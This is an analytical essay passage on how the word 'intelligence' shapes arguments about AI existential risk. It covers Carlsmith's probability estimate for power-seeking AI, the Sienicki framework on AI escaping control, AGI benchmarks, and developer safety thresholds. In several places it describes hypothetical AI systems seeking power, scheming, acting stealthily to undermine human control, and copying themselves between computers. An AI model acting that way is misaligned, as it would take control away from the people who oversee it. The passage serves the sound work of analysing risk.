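| It will be much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage (over $1 trillion in total) | 65% |
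| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The last premise is partly a value judgement. Carlsmith is concerned about systems that take power from humans, but he does not assume that it is always good for humans to keep it.

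Müller and Cannon's charge that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses does not apply to Carlsmith's version, because all six premises concern systems with the same three properties, and none of them is the claim that any goal can go with any level of ability. Carlsmith's version relies instead on the premise that safe systems are difficult to build. Someone who thinks that highly capable systems would usually reflect on their goals and reject harmful ones can therefore give that premise a lower probability. Lowering it from 40% to 10% and keeping the others the same reduces the overall probability to about 1.3%.

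Readers may still misjudge the fifth premise in another way, by picturing an all-round superintelligence when the definition of advanced capability requires less. A system could meet the definition by being the world's best engineer, but taking power from nearly everyone might also require strategy and persuasion. Carlsmith acknowledges that he deliberately included weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening even in large numbers. Picturing a superintelligence therefore makes the premise look more probable than the definition justifies.

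Carlsmith's distinction between failures of competence and failures of objectives also helps clarify the word "stupid". An AI that is trying to make money for its owner might lose it by misjudging a share price. Carlsmith calls such behaviour unintended but not misaligned, because the fault lies in the system's competence. Misaligned behaviour comes from a problem with the system's objectives and is typically competent. He compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. People might call either employee stupid, but more training in bookkeeping would not stop the thief from stealing and would make the theft harder to detect.

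Carlsmith's argument still depends on terms such as "objectives" and "planning", and he lists confusion about them among the most likely ways the argument could mislead. Chalmers would recommend applying the test again to these terms. Carlsmith considers talking only about unintended or catastrophic behaviour, but that makes it harder to explain why anyone should expect an AI to seek power. He keeps the terms and assumes fairly little about them. A system's objectives don't have to be simple, long-term or constant, and the system doesn't have to maximise expected utility. This makes the argument less vulnerable to the objection that real systems have no single fixed goal. It also weakens the reason to expect extreme behaviour, since a system whose objectives keep changing may not pursue power for long.

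*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) compresses the argument further, reducing one step to the claim that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. It also discusses whether systems will know that they are AIs and know whether they are in training or in use, which affects how much developers can learn from testing them.

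Good's argument that machines will design better machines can also be made without the word "intelligence", since it works even if it is only about programming ability. But gains in programming lead to dangerous abilities only if they bring gains in strategy or persuasion too, and whether they do is another question of fact.

### A restatement in terms of failures

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, replace intelligence with several factors. For an AI that escapes control by its own actions, they treat the risk as depending on its capability, autonomy, access to the outside world and skill at dealing with opponents, and on how long it can keep operating, how far its behaviour departs from what its developers intended, and how weak the safeguards are. Different combinations of these could be dangerous. For instance, a single action might do great harm without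 any long-term planning.

Suppose two copies of the same model advise on a dam. One can only recommend opening the gates, while the other can open them. They would score the same on any test of reasoning, but the second could flood a town downstream before anyone had read its recommendation. Engineers could reduce the danger by removing its access to the gates, without making it any worse at reasoning. The first copy could also do harm, because operators who have stopped checking its advice might open the gates themselves.

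Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish between recoverable and permanent disasters. People might recover even from great damage caused by an AI, so the claim that it could cause such damage and the claim that the damage would be permanent need separate evidence. This distinction is a useful check on stories that move quickly from a clever machine to human extinction.

But the framework gives no probabilities, and it lists the factors without saying how to measure or combine them. It treats capability and misalignment as separate factors but does not assume the orthogonality thesis, because Sienicki and Sienicki explicitly leave open whether the factors are independent. A critic who believes that more capable systems tend to have better goals can therefore accept the whole list and still argue that misalignment falls as capability rises.

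### Why people still fight over the word

Chalmers thinks that words sometimes matter. Whether an interrogation counts as "torture" may be a verbal question, but the answer can change what people are willing to permit. He borrows the phrase "the ethics of terminology" from the philosopher Charles Peirce for questions about what a word ought to mean, given what people use it for. The dispute among astronomers about whether Pluto is a planet is an example.

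"Intelligent" is a term of praise, and people have used supposed differences in intelligence to justify the rule of men over women and of colonisers over the people they conquered, as the philosopher Stephen Cave describes in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020). He argues that this link between intelligence and dominance also contributes to the fear of superintelligence, because people who have learned that more intelligent people rule will expect a more intelligent machine to rule them.

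Cave's history may explain why the fear comes easily to some people, but it can't show that the fear is mistaken, because Carlsmith doesn't assume that the intelligent are entitled to rule or always do. It does give a reason to be careful with the popular comparison to chimpanzees, whose fate is often said to depend on humans because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice has never depended on chimpanzees.

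The standard for calling a machine intelligent has also moved. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), the historian Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever a computer learned to do something new, such as play good draughts, critics replied that it wasn't really thinking. People call this pattern the AI effect. Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program that could beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. When Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, people mostly concluded that chess required less general intelligence than they had thought.

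That was a reasonable conclusion, since Deep Blue could do nothing else. But anyone who responds the same way to every new ability will never have to call a machine intelligent. The claim that no intelligent system would take over would then be true whatever machines did, so it would offer no protection against a takeover.

The word also affects what people expect. A government told that a system is superintelligent might assume it is wise and so trust its advice on pensions or war. Others may conclude that anything less than a superintelligence must be safe. Sienicki and Sienicki reject this inference because a system with narrower abilities could still do serious harm if many institutions relied on it. They add that this does not show such a system could cause human extinction. A list of what a particular system can do is less likely to lead to either mistake.

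### What current definitions measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks, but definitions differ on how to test for this. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares a system with a well-educated adult in ten equally weighted areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems and long-term memory. The areas are based on a psychological theory of human abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, and neither could store new long-term memories as people do.

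This battery is human-like in a limited sense. It tests common sense and the ability to work out what other people are thinking, which are both parts of human-like judgement, but not whether the test-taker cares about those people or would question a bad goal. A well-educated person who committed fraud without misgivings could therefore get full marks. The equal weights are also open to dispute, because a system that was perfect in nine areas but could form no new memories would score 90% and still struggle to run a business for a week.

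Rendall and colleagues also define AGI and superintelligence by performance. For them, AGI would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence would be far more capable than that. They mention that a few people think AGI has already arrived. Much of that dispute would probably disappear if the two sides stopped using the term and listed the tasks that existing systems can and can't do.

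Developers' safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs stronger protection, mostly cover specific dangers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. One test for its highest cybersecurity level is whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers models that understand their situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control if nobody adds further safeguards.

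These thresholds measure parts of instrumental effectiveness. They depend on what a model could do rather than what it would do, so a model with good judgement can still cross them. Setting them this way is a sensible precaution while developers can't reliably tell good judgement from an imitation of it. It also means that crossing a threshold is no evidence that a model is inclined to do harm.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. This description depends on the outcome rather than on how intelligent the systems are, so it covers both a single brilliant AI that schemes and many mediocre agents that nobody can switch off. It is also broader than an AI takeover. Agents that kept copying themselves from one computer to another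 might be impossible to stop and still have very little influence over humanity's future.
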